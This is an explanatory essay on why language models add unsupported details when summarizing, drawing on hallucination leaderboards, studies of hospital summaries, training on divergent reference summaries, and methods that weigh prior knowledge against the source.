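Vectara has published a leaderboard of hallucination rates since 2023. Each model gets the same articles and the same instruction to summarize them, and HHEM scores the summaries. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below the threshold. Refusals do not count toward the rate.

The original test set had about 1,000 articles from sources such as the BBC, CNN and Wikipedia, with a median length of 217 words. By August 2025 the best models had hallucination rates between 0.6 and 1.3 percent, according to a copy of the table in Ecosyste.ms' *Hallucination Leaderboard*. These rates were so close that the ranking no longer separated the top models well.

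In late 2025 Vectara replaced the test set with more than 7,700 articles on subjects including law, medicine, finance and technology. Some are as long as 32,000 tokens, and about half are complex texts such as technical manuals. The new prompt limits a summary to 20 percent of the article's length and includes the instructions "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." Even a true and helpful addition therefore counts as an error.

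Rates on the new set are much higher:

| Model | Hallucination rate | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% | Late 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% | Late 2025 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.3% | May 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4% | May 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6% | May 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | May 2026 |

The May figures come from CodingFleet, a software company's blog that reproduced Vectara's table. They predate Claude Opus 4.8. DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard* page identifies the detector used for the May 2026 version as HHEM-2.3, a commercial model that outsiders cannot inspect.

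The articles changed between the two measurements, so the jump from about 1 percent to about 10 percent does not mean that models got worse. Vectara found higher rates for longer articles and for more complex ones. Long, technical articles may be harder for models to summarize and also harder for HHEM to judge, so some of the increase could come from detector errors.

### Reasoning models

On both test sets, many models that write out their reasoning before answering have high rates. When Vectara introduced the new set, it reported rates above 10 percent for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, while the small and fast Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate. Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* had earlier compared four pairs of related models on the original set:

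| Pair (reasoning model second) | Rate without reasoning | Rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3.9% | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 3.0% | 16.1% |

The reasoning model has the higher rate in every pair, but the gap is under one percentage point in two pairs and over ten in the other two. Reasoning may therefore matter less than something particular to how the developers trained R1 and QwQ.

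Vectara tested this by putting the reasoning R1 wrote for each article into V3's prompt. If additions in R1's reasoning were leaking into its summaries, V3 should have picked some of them up. Instead, V3's rate fell from 3.9 to 3.3 percent, a change small enough to be chance. When Vectara told V3 to think step by step, the rate fell to 1.5 percent. At least for this pair of models, neither reasoning itself nor the text of R1's reasoning seems to explain R1's high rate. The difference more likely comes from what R1 learned in training, though the experiment doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

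Vectara also examined the details R1 added. R1 called *Weekly Idol* a "South Korean" television show when summarizing a one-line article about the show and its two hosts. It described the film *Rio* as "animated" and identified an unnamed disease with 150,000 reported cases as COVID-19. All three details are true, but none is in the article being summarized. In its summary of a report about a police raid on a "grow house", R1 changed "plants" to "cannabis". That is a safe guess, like "without heating", but no one can confirm from general knowledge what was in a particular warehouse.

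To check HHEM's verdicts, five people reviewed 50 articles for which it had flagged one model's summary and passed the other's:

| Model | Summaries with a hallucination | Benign | Not benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 of 50 | 33 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19 of 50 | 7 | 12 |

The two models had almost the same number of non-benign hallucinations, so nearly all of the difference came from additions that readers would accept. The sample contains only articles on which HHEM gave the models opposite verdicts, so these proportions don't apply to their summaries in general. But they suggest that R1's high rate came more from adding unrequested background knowledge than from getting the article wrong.

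Vectara used the same sample to compare detectors. HHEM agreed with the human reviewers on 88 percent of R1's summaries, while a language model with a simple judging prompt agreed on only 14 percent. The reviewers had found hallucinations in 46 of the 50 R1 summaries, so a detector that flagged every summary would have agreed with them on 92 percent. The sample therefore provides little evidence of whether HHEM can recognize a faithful R1 summary, although Vectara, which sells HHEM, presents the comparison as a reason to use it.

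The simple judge agreed with the reviewers on 14 percent of R1's summaries. Passing every summary would have produced 8 percent agreement, so the judge was missing almost all of R1's additions. Instructing it to work through each summary sentence by sentence raised agreement to 78 percent. On V3's summaries, where the labels were more evenly split, HHEM agreed with the reviewers 70 percent of the time and the judges 62 to 67 percent, compared with 62 percent for passing every summary.

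### What a detector's ranking can show

The choice of detector can reverse a comparison. On HHEM's original test, GPT-4o had a rate of 1.5 percent and R1 had 14.3 percent. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists rates of 15.85 percent for GPT-4o and 9.78 percent for a later version of R1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another reasoning model, has a rate of 6.65 percent, close to the best result.

Several things changed between the two tests. FaithJudge's leaderboard uses different articles, many chosen because they had caused errors before, and it includes question answering and descriptions of businesses as well as summaries. The later R1 may also have been better. But FaithJudge often doesn't count benign additions as errors, and those made up most of R1's errors in Vectara's sample, so a model that adds true background details will look better on FaithJudge than on a test that penalizes them.

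Tamber and colleagues also compared the rankings from Vectara's HHEM leaderboard and FaithJudge with the human ranking of the ten models in FaithBench. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, the HHEM leaderboard reversed the human order for 16 and FaithJudge for 6. A random ranking would reverse about 22. Some of the disagreement with HHEM is expected, because its leaderboard covered many more articles than the difficult ones in FaithBench.

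A detector's errors affect the reported rate in a predictable way. Let t be the true share of unfaithful summaries, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of faithful summaries that it wrongly flags. The reported rate is then

r = t × s + (1 − t) × f

A detector can produce different rates of unfaithfulness for two equally faithful models if it wrongly flags one model's faithful summaries more often. In an illustrative case, both models are unfaithful in 5 percent of their summaries, and the detector catches 80 percent of those. If it also wrongly flags 3 percent of the first model's faithful summaries and 8 percent of the second's, perhaps because the second model rewords more, the measured rates are 6.9 and 11.6 percent.

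However, false alarms cannot explain everything. A model's reported rate includes false alarms, so if that rate is 3.3 percent, at most 3.3 percent of its summaries can be falsely flagged. For false alarms to account for most of another model's 13.6 percent rate on the same articles, HHEM would have to falsely flag that model's summaries far more often. That is possible, but it would require a large difference in style between the two models. A much smaller difference could explain a gap of one or two percentage points.

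Length is another possible explanation, because a longer summary contains more claims that could be wrong. If each claim has the same independent chance q of being unsupported, a summary with n claims has at least one unsupported claim with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Length alone could explain the gap between V3's 3.9 percent and R1's 14.3 percent only if R1's summaries contained almost four times as many claims. For Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the ratio would have to be more than four. Differences that large are unlikely when both models are writing concise summaries of the same articles, and the new prompt also caps the length. R1's known additions, such as "animated", barely lengthen a summary. But length could explain the whole gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro at 10.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 at 12.0 percent, which would require only about 16 percent more claims.

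The leaderboard therefore gives fair evidence of large differences between models under its own strict rules, but weak evidence about the order of models with similar rates. It also counts misstatements of the source together with additions, so a rate of 10 percent does not mean that 10 percent of summaries contain an addition. A model could rank well by copying passages, as Tamber and colleagues point out, so a good rank does not show that its summaries are useful. Copying could also earn a high reward when developers train models on entailment scores.

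### Rates in hospital records

Studies of medical summaries often involve clinicians, who can judge details that a general detector would miss. Bodanki and colleagues evaluated a commercial summarizer, Epic's IP Insights, across seven hospitals in 2026. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), they split its summaries into small factual statements and checked each one with an automatic detector. The detector flagged 11.79 percent of the 40,452 statements in 671 summaries, or about seven per summary.

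Physicians checked the detector on a separate set of five summaries and agreed with it on 286 of 295 statements (96.95 percent). If all nine disagreements were false alarms, and false alarms were as common in other summaries, the measured rate of unsupported details would fall by only about three percentage points. But five summaries are too few to rule out larger problems in other kinds of cases.

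The tool also used an average of 5.8 percent of the notes available for each patient. A statement with no basis in those notes might still have support elsewhere in the record, so the rate depends on which notes the detector searched. When the researchers had the tool write 385 summaries a second time, only 37.9 percent of the pairs had the same meaning, so the facts a doctor sees can depend on which version the tool produces.

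Doctors reported a much lower figure in another 2026 study. Grolleau and colleagues tested AI drafts of hospital summaries for ten weeks on a ward at Stanford Health Care, where doctors could use, edit or ignore each draft. According to the medical reference service epocrates, the doctors put missing information at 25 percent, factual mistakes at 20 percent and made-up content at 2 percent. They knew the patients, which helps in spotting an invented detail, but they were also working on a ward, and a plausible addition is easy to overlook in a draft that is mostly right.

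The reported rate of hallucinations depends on whether a study counts whole summaries or single sentences. Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reports hallucinations in 42 percent of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits, most often in the treatment plan section. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47 percent of them. At that rate, if errors were independent, a 37-sentence note would have about a 42 percent chance of containing at least one. The two studies also used different models and tasks, but the difference in what they counted could explain most of the gap.

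## Training on summaries that say more than their sources

People who write reference summaries often know things that the source leaves out. A model trained on their summaries may learn to add details too. The argument runs as follows:

1. Many reference summaries contain additions, a mismatch that researchers call reference divergence.
2. Training penalizes a model for giving low probability to any word in the reference, whether or not the source supports that word.
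3. The source does not determine the missing fact, so the model cannot work it out.
4. The model therefore learns to supply a detail of the right kind and guesses which one.

### What the training loss rewards

In an illustrative training set, 75 percent of the references give a date that is not in the source. If nothing in a source shows whether its reference will include a date, the model has to settle on a single probability q of giving one. Its average penalty for that choice is

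L(q) = −0.75 × ln q − 0.25 × ln(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.75, where it equals about 0.56. A cautious model with q = 0.05 would have a penalty of about 2.26, and a model that never gave an unsupported date would have an infinite one. The loss-minimizing model therefore gives a date in 75 percent of its summaries.

The model still has to choose the date. If it includes a date in 75 percent of its summaries and its best guess is right one time in five, 60 percent of its summaries (0.75 × 0.8) have a wrong date and 15 percent have a correct one. The human writers knew the dates, so their reference summaries could all be true.

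Greedy decoding can make this better or worse, depending on the wording. If the word "on" introduces the date, it has a probability of 0.75, so greedy decoding always picks it, which puts a wrong date in 80 percent of summaries. If the day follows directly, as in many headlines, the likeliest day has a probability of only 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. This is lower than the 0.25 probability of leaving the date out, so greedy decoding never gives a date.

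Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, give an example from Gigaword, a large collection of news texts and their headlines. The text announces Microsoft's first new operating system in five years, and the headline adds that businesses can get it "Thursday". Kang and Hashimoto point out that a model assigning this headline a high probability must also invent dates for other articles.

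They sorted 300 of the headlines by hand and found that 35 percent required facts that were not in the text. A standard model's average loss was 34.3 on those headlines and 20.5 on those the text entailed. The 35 percent produced almost half of the total loss, so training strongly pushes the model to make such headlines more probable.

### BBC articles and their opening sentences

The best-known measurements come from a 2020 study by Maynez and colleagues, which tested systems trained on XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles. Those systems are now long out of date. In XSum, each article's opening sentence is the reference summary and the rest is the source. A journalist who gives a footballer's full name in the opening sentence may use only the surname after that, so the summary can contain a first name that the source lacks.

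For each of 500 articles, the researchers collected five summaries, four written by models and one by the journalist. Three trained annotators marked every unsupported stretch of text. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one word in common, so the percentages below are conservative.

| Writer | Any hallucination | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Extrinsic, but judged true |
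|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator network | 75.3% | 63.3% | 19.9% | 2.2% |
| TConvS2S | 78.5% | 71.5% | 17.7% | 5.0% |
| TranS2S | 79.3% | 68.1% | 19.1% | 3.4% |
| BertS2S | 73.1% | 64.1% | 16.9% | 6.6% |
| BBC journalists | 76.9% | 73.1% | 7.4% | Not tested |

The models learned to add details roughly as often as the journalists did, as the argument predicts, but they didn't learn the facts that the journalists knew. The journalists' additions were presumably true, whereas over 90 percent of the models' extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous by the study's strict standard.

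Three of the four models also started from random weights, with no earlier training on general text, so their tendency to add details must have come largely from the BBC examples. BertS2S, the only one that started from a pretrained model, had the largest share of true additions.

Divergence explains less about intrinsic hallucinations, in which a summary misstates its source. The models made these errors more than twice as often as the journalists, which suggests they also processed the articles poorly.

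Later work confirms that the problem extends beyond XSum's 500 test articles. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) cites a manual review of XL-Sum, a larger BBC collection, in which 37.37 percent of the English summaries contained information that readers could not infer from the article. Differences in reviewers and articles may explain much of the gap between this figure and 73.1 percent.

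Some reference summaries do not belong to their articles. In an XSum example from *PrefixNLI* (2025), the article is about a rowing race and the reference is about two men assaulted by a gang in County Antrim. The same paper tests a method that steers a model away from unsupported words. The method made summaries more faithful but lowered their ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with the reference. Developers who chose models by that score would have favored the ones that imitated the references' unsupported details.

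### Changing the training examples

If additions in the references cause additions in the output, removing them should help. Researchers have tried this in several ways.

Kang and Hashimoto's method, loss truncation, uses the fact that headlines containing facts that aren't in the article tend to have a high loss. Training begins on all the data. The program then keeps a running estimate of the loss distribution and ignores the examples with the highest losses. In the headline experiment it dropped the top 60 percent, so it must have discarded many faithful headlines too.

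Crowd workers then rated how much of each headline's information was in the article. The new method averaged 3.79, compared with 3.51 for a standard model using beam search, which looks for a highly probable output, and 2.96 for the same model with random sampling. The human headlines scored 3.63, so the model was rated slightly more faithful than the examples it had learned from. However, Kang and Hashimoto generated many candidates with the new model and kept one from the most probable tenth, so the effect of this selection can't be separated from that of the training in these ratings.

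A more direct approach is to remove references that contain unsupported names or numbers. *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (2021) describes a filter that kept an XSum pair only if every name, date and number in the reference also appeared in the article. Only 62,700 of about 204,000 training pairs passed. The researchers trained the summarizer PEGASUS on the full and filtered sets and measured how many of the names and numbers in its summaries came from the article:

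| Test articles | Trained on all pairs | Trained on filtered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reference uses only names and numbers from the article | 80.0% | 88.7% |
| Reference adds others | 36.1% | 50.1% |

Human ratings of faithfulness also rose, but not by enough to rule out chance. Even after filtering, about half of the names and numbers in the harder group had no match in the article.

One of the test articles reports that the football club Walsall had signed Leahy, a defender, from Falkirk. The reference summary adds his first name, Luke, and a two-year contract, neither of which is in the article. Models trained on all the pairs called him Paddy or Liam and gave the contract as two or three years. Models trained on the filtered pairs gave no contract length but still added a first name (Declan, Paddy or Conor). These names suit an Irish surname, so the models were not picking at random.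 Since the filtered references contained no outside names, something other than reference divergence must have helped to produce the added names.

Different filters also reject different references. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) used an automatic consistency score and kept 58 percent of XSum's training pairs and 54 percent of those from CNN/DailyMail, another news collection. But only about 30 percent of CNN/DailyMail's references fail the test of names and numbers, compared with 69 percent of XSum's.

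Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) ran the cleanest experiment, in which the reference summaries were edited by hand and nothing else was changed. For *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, they took 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients leaving hospital. Two medical students in their final stage of training compared each summary with the section of the record that describes the hospital stay. They found 286 hallucinations, nearly all of them unsupported details. Most were probably not mistakes, because the doctors knew the patients and could draw on the rest of the record.

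The researchers then removed or replaced these details to make a cleaned copy of the 100 summaries. They fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, once on each version. They also gave GPT-4 five examples from one version or the other in its prompt, or none at all. Each setup summarized the same 20 records:

| Model | Examples | Hallucinations per summary | Missing key facts per summary |
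|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 |
| Llama 2 | 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4 | 5 original | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4 | 5 cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4 | None | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Cleaning the training examples cut Llama 2's hallucinations by 40 percent. Its summaries stayed about the same length and left out no more key facts than before, so the improvement did not come simply from writing less. In one test, the record mentioned that the patient took the diabetes drug metformin but gave no dose. The model trained on the original summaries wrote that the patient should increase it to 1000 mg twice a day, while the model trained on the cleaned ones wrote that the patient should continue taking medications as before.

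With only 20 records and large differences between summaries, chance could explain part of the drop. Unsupported medical conditions fell from 16 to 7, but the catch-all category of unsupported words fell only from 11 to 10. The remaining 1.55 hallucinations must have other causes, unless the annotators missed many additions when cleaning the examples.

A more recent method trains the model on its mistakes as well as on good examples. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, had four small open models summarize news and dialogues, then used GPT-4o to mark the unfaithful phrases. The comparison model learned only from summaries with no marked phrases. One alternative, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty for each marked token:

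−ln(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the model gives the token. If GPT-4o had marked "engineer" in a boiler summary and the model gave it an illustrative probability of 0.85, the penalty would be 1.90. Lowering the probability to 0.10 would reduce the penalty to 0.11. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such term and discourages a word only indirectly, by making other words more likely.

For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the average faithfulness score on dialogues rose from 4.58 to 4.75 out of 5. Another method, which fine-tunes a separate model on unfaithful summaries and subtracts the resulting change in its weights, reached 4.76. The gains are small, and GPT-4o both marked the unsupported phrases used in training and gave the scores, so the models may partly have learned to avoid what GPT-4o detects. Scores from AlignScore, a separate detector, also improved. The experiment shows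 that training can discourage particular unsupported phrases, but it is weaker evidence about where the habit began, because the marked phrases came from models rather than human references.

### Imitating writers who know more

A broader version of the argument applies to any model that learns by imitating people. The AI researcher Leo Gao set it out in a 2021 post, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Behavior cloning means training a model to reproduce what human experts did, as supervised fine-tuning does. If the expert knew a fact h that the model cannot see, the probability of the expert's text x, from the model's position, is

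P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) × P(h)

Sampling from this distribution is equivalent to guessing h and then writing as if the guess were an observed fact. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to the boiler visitor being an engineer, 0.3 to a handyman and 0.1 to the landlord himself. Human writers who knew the answer would have stated it, so a model that imitates them perfectly would write "an engineer" 60 percent of the time, with no "probably". Gao's main worry is that nothing in the output shows that the model had to guess.

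Gao also expects the problem to persist in much more capable models, because imitation doesn't train them to express their own uncertainty. Developers could in principle give the model everything the expert knew, but people rely on too much unstated information for that to be practical.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a 2023 talk. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers would also learn to hallucinate more, because the small model has learned fewer facts than ChatGPT. He proposed adding examples of expressing uncertainty or admitting an error, and using reinforcement learning to teach the model when to do so.

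This argument is about what the model has already learned, while reference divergence is about what the source contains. If a reference adds "Jean-Claude" to "Mr Juncker" and the model has learned the name, the example trains it to use its memory, whereas adding "Luke" to an obscure footballer's surname trains it to guess.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the claim on factual questions that a model had to answer from memory. They first asked a base model each question many times and classed the fact as unknown if it never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. A simple formula fitted the resulting test accuracy well:

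accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model had learned to answer correctly, and U is the same share for unknown facts. Learning unknown facts therefore made the model worse at answering other questions. The damage came late in training because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data. After 50 passes over a set containing only unknown facts, accuracy on the questions the model had originally known best was 56 percent, compared with 96 percent at the early stopping point.

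This supports only part of the argument, because every test question called for an answer, so the experiment measured lost accuracy rather than a greater willingness to guess. Stopping training early would avoid most of the harm that Gekhman and colleagues found. But a general habit, such as giving every footballer a first name, might be learned sooner than thousands of separate facts, because many examples reinforce it.

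*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) provides more direct evidence about guessing. When a fine-tuned model is asked a question it lacks the knowledge to answer, its wrong answers tend to resemble the responses paired with unfamiliar examples in training. Changing those responses to "I don't know" can therefore change how the model answers such questions. Most research on this effect uses questions without a source text, as *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) notes, so the size of the effect in summarization is uncertain.

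### Models without these examples

The main objection to blaming the references is that models add details even without being fine-tuned on such a collection. In one of the hospital tests, Hegselmann and colleagues gave GPT-4 no example summaries and still found nine hallucinations in its 20 summaries. They found 14 when it had five original examples and eight when it had five cleaned ones. The doctors' summaries may have made GPT-4 hallucinate more, but they cannot explain the nine hallucinations it produced without any examples.

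The models that Huang and colleagues used to build their training data also worked from a prompt. GPT-4o marked unfaithful phrases in 17 to 30 percent of the summaries by the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, depending on the collection, and in 64 to 83 percent of those by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. These rates include misstatements as well as additions. On XSum articles, the larger model's rate was 25 percent, far below the 73 to 79 percent for older systems trained on XSum's references. The models and the judges both differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to training on the references.

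Nobody outside the companies that train language models can be sure that a prompted model has never learned from divergent summaries. Its pretraining text may include news pages, where the opening sentence often gives details that the rest of the story does not repeat, and its fine-tuning data may include older summary collections. Reference divergence could therefore still be one reason current models add details. Testing this would require training two models from scratch, one of them without any short texts that say more than the longer texts they accompany. Such texts are too common on the web to remove easily.

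## When prior knowledge outweighs the source

Even the models that learned only from summaries with no outside names gave the footballer Leahy a first name, probably from what they had learned earlier about Irish names. Prior knowledge can supply a detail the source leaves out, and it sometimes overrides one the source states.

### Comparing predictions with and without the source

To measure how much a word owes to prior knowledge, researchers run a model twice on the same unfinished summary, once with the source in the prompt and once without it. This gives two probabilities for each possible next token y:

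p(y | source, prefix) and p(y | prefix)

The prefix is the summary so far. If a token is likely in both runs, the source did little to produce it.

Suppose the boiler summary has reached "who will send". The table gives a new set of illustrative probabilities and treats "an engineer" as a single step:

| Continuation | With the note | Without the note | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an engineer" | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
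| "someone" | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10 |

"An engineer" is the likelier continuation, but the note raises its probability by only a fifth, whereas it makes "someone" ten times as likely. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information between the token and the source:

PMI = log p(y | source, prefix) − log p(y | prefix)

With natural logarithms, it is 0.18 for "an engineer" and 2.30 for "someone".

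The run without the source measures more than prior knowledge, because the prefix can contain details from the source. *CoCoA* (2025) uses this comparison to steer a model's output. Its second prompt asks for a one-sentence summary of "the document" but leaves the document out, so the first word is a blind guess. By the time the summary reaches "who will send", however, the prefix has already mentioned Dana, her landlord and the lack of heating, which all make "an engineer" more likely.

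A high ratio doesn't prove that the source supports a word. After "Left without", the probability of "heating" might be 0.50 with the note and 0.02 without it. The ratio is 25, even though "heating" is an addition. The note mentions a boiler, and the model's prior knowledge connects boilers with heating.

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024) suspect that a source's topic prompts a model to write whatever is common in texts on that topic. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*, they therefore compare each token's probability given the source with its probability given the topic alone. If "heating" had a probability of 0.50 given the source and 0.40 given only the topic of a broken boiler, the ratio would fall to 1.25. The method made XSum summaries more faithful.

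A low ratio doesn't prove that a word is unsupported, either. If an article says that Paris is the capital of France, a model would probably write "Paris" with or without the article. The comparison shows what made a word likely, and a detector still has to check whether the source supports it.

### Uncertainty where additions begin

In *Controlled Hallucinations*, Filippova (2020) used an early version of this comparison to find unsupported words in training data. The data came from WikiBio, which pairs tables of facts about people with the opening sentences of their biographies. She trained two networks of the same design to write the sentences, but gave only one of them the tables.

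Suppose a sentence calls someone "a french writer" and the table gives the profession but not the nationality. The network with the table predicts "writer" as the next word, so it gives "french" a very low probability. The network without the table doesn't make that prediction and gives "french" a somewhat higher probability. Filippova counted the words that the first network failed to predict and to which the second gave a higher probability, and used their share of the sentence as a hallucination score.

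She then labeled each training example with one of five score levels and asked the trained model for output at the lowest level. Human raters judged 66 percent of its sentences faithful, compared with 51 percent for a model trained without labels, and both models conveyed the same number of facts from the tables. These were small networks that described tables rather than summarizing text, but the result shows that the comparison identifies words that matter for faithfulness.

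van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, asked when a summarizer is most likely to go beyond its source. They measured its uncertainty at each step by the entropy of its next-token probabilities:

H = −Σ p(y | source, prefix) × log p(y | source, prefix)

Entropy is high when a model spreads probability across many possible next tokens. In human-annotated XSum summaries, entropy was higher on average at the first token of an unsupported phrase than at supported tokens. Van der Poel and colleagues suggest that an uncertain model falls back on text that was common in training.

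Their method therefore subtracts a multiple of log p(y | prefix) from a token's score, but only when entropy is above a threshold. For both models they tested, one automatic factuality score rose slightly and another fell. With the new method, the weaker model summarized an article about a drunk driver who had killed a motorcyclist and wrote that the crash had "killed a couple". Reducing the weight of prior knowledge doesn't ensure that the model uses the right detail from the source instead.

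The uncertainty is also brief. *Unsupervised Token-level Hallucination Detection from Summary Generation By-products* (Marfurt and Henderson, 2022) found that entropy is high at the first token of an added phrase and low for the rest. In the boiler summary, it would be low for "engineer" after "an".

Uncertainty is a weak warning sign on its own, since it may also arise when a model has two good paraphrases to choose from. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) reports that token-level signs of memorization are weak in modern models. Existing methods scored only 0.55 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, at detecting when a model relied on memory rather than the supplied text.

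### Reducing the weight of prior knowledge

If prior knowledge causes additions, a summarizer that gives it less weight should add less. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, tested this with context-aware decoding, which needs no further training. It gives every possible next token the score

score(y) = p(y | source, prefix) × [p(y | source, prefix) / p(y | prefix)]^α

and then rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. The strength α controls how much the ratio counts, and α = 0 is ordinary decoding. At α = 1, the score is the square of the probability with the source, divided by the probability without it:

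- "an engineer": 0.30² / 0.25 = 0.36
- "someone": 0.20² / 0.02 = 2.0

"Someone" now scores much higher than "an engineer", and it scores higher whenever α is above about 0.19. But the same formula also strengthens "heating", whose score at α = 1 is 0.50² / 0.02 = 12.5. Context-aware decoding would fix one of the two additions in the boiler summary and probably make the other more likely.

Shi and colleagues used α = 0.5 to summarize news with eight models, and faithfulness scores improved for all of them. On XSum, the score from an automatic factuality detector rose by 7 to 21 points for the six base models (from 47.7 to 66.4 for LLaMA 30B, for example). It rose by only 4 and 5 points for the two models fine-tuned to follow instructions, which fits other evidence that fine-tuning changes how much a model relies on its prompt.

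One XSum article reports the death of an Irish actor and gives his surname, Lally, but not his first name or age. With ordinary decoding, a model called him "Pat Lally" and said he was 82. With context-aware decoding, the model left out both details and mentioned two television series that the article names.

This is direct evidence that prior knowledge contributes to additions, because only the weight given to that knowledge changed. The size of the effect is less certain because the models are old, no person checked the summaries, and ordinary decoding used random sampling, which leaves more room for improvement than greedy decoding would.

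### Nationalities guessed from names

*When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest demonstration of this in summarization. The researchers collected the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies of more than 9,000 people of 15 nationalities, each of which stated the person's nationality. They replaced the name with that of someone from another country, left the rest unchanged, and had two models summarize the result.

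One paragraph described Antoine Richard, a former athlete from France who had won several French sprint titles. When the researchers changed his name to Naoki Tsukahara, the summary said that he "was born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother". The paragraph mentioned neither Japan nor his parents.

The researchers counted a summary as a hallucination if it gave the nationality associated with the new name instead of the one stated in the text. They sampled 400 altered biographies for each pair of countries. Both summarizers, BART and PEGASUS, had been fine-tuned on XSum. In a separate test, the researchers gave the pretrained versions only a name and asked them to complete a sentence stating the person's country of citizenship.

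| Origin of the new name | BART: wrong nationality in summary | PEGASUS: wrong nationality in summary | BART: country guessed from name | PEGASUS: country guessed from name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 2.8% | 0.6% | 14.3% | 12.3% |
| Europe | 13.1% | 1.4% | 54.5% | 18.5% |
| Asia | 27.1% | 4.6% | 71.2% | 44.0% |
| Africa | 3.7% | 1.6% | 35.3% | 15.7% |

The more reliably a model could predict a country from people's names, the more often it wrongly included that country in its summaries. Across the 15 countries, the rank correlation was about 0.8 for both models, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the countries in the same order. Ladhak and colleagues suggest that some names point to a single country more clearly than others. For instance, Korean names mostly suggest Korea, whereas Swahili is shared by several African countries.

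The researchers repeated the test with names from outside Wikipedia, because Wikipedia is a common source of training text and the models might have remembered the people whose names were inserted. The rates were 26 percent for Chinese names and 32 percent for Vietnamese names, compared with 4 percent for German names and 2 percent for French names. Because the pattern also appeared with unfamiliar people, it suggests that the models relied on general associations with names.

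PEGASUS made far fewer of these errors, but its weaker associations may not be the only reason. The passages it copied from the source averaged 8.5 tokens, compared with 2.0 for BART, so it had fewer chances to add a nationality that the source didn't give.

How often the error occurred depended on how BART was fine-tuned. Its overall rate was 12.9 percent after ordinary fine-tuning on XSum, 6.7 percent when the researchers trained only small modules added to the network, and 4.6 percent when they trained only the last layer, although that last model also copied more. Fine-tuning on two other news collections with cleaner reference summaries also lowered the rate. In every case, though, the errors remained most common for the countries that BART most readily associated with names.

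Reference summaries can teach a model to state a nationality, and prior knowledge influences which one it picks. BART and PEGASUS are old and small, and the study covers only one type of detail. But the researchers changed only the name, so the name must have caused the wrong nationality. Here prior knowledge overrode a fact that the source stated. The boiler note doesn't say who is coming, so a model can add "an engineer" without overriding a stated fact.

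### Familiar claims look better supported

Prior knowledge also affects whether models classify a claim as supported by a text. They are more likely to label the claim as entailed by the text if it is familiar from training. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls this effect attestation bias.

They took pairs such as "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" and "George Bush is a politician from Texas", where the first sentence entails the second, and replaced the verb phrase in the first with a random one, as in "George Bush resided in Texas", so that it should no longer entail the second. Separately, they asked each model whether the second sentence was true, false or unknown. When a model answered "true", it was about twice as likely to wrongly classify the altered sentence as entailing the second (1.9 times for LLaMA,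 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM).

A manual check found that about 10 percent of the altered sentences still entailed the claim, so some of these apparent errors were correct answers. However, another experiment supports the same explanation. Replacing the names in the original pairs with other well-known names did not change the correct answers, but it reduced the share of true entailments that GPT-3.5 recognized from 92 to 55 percent, apparently because the model had been using the names to recall facts.

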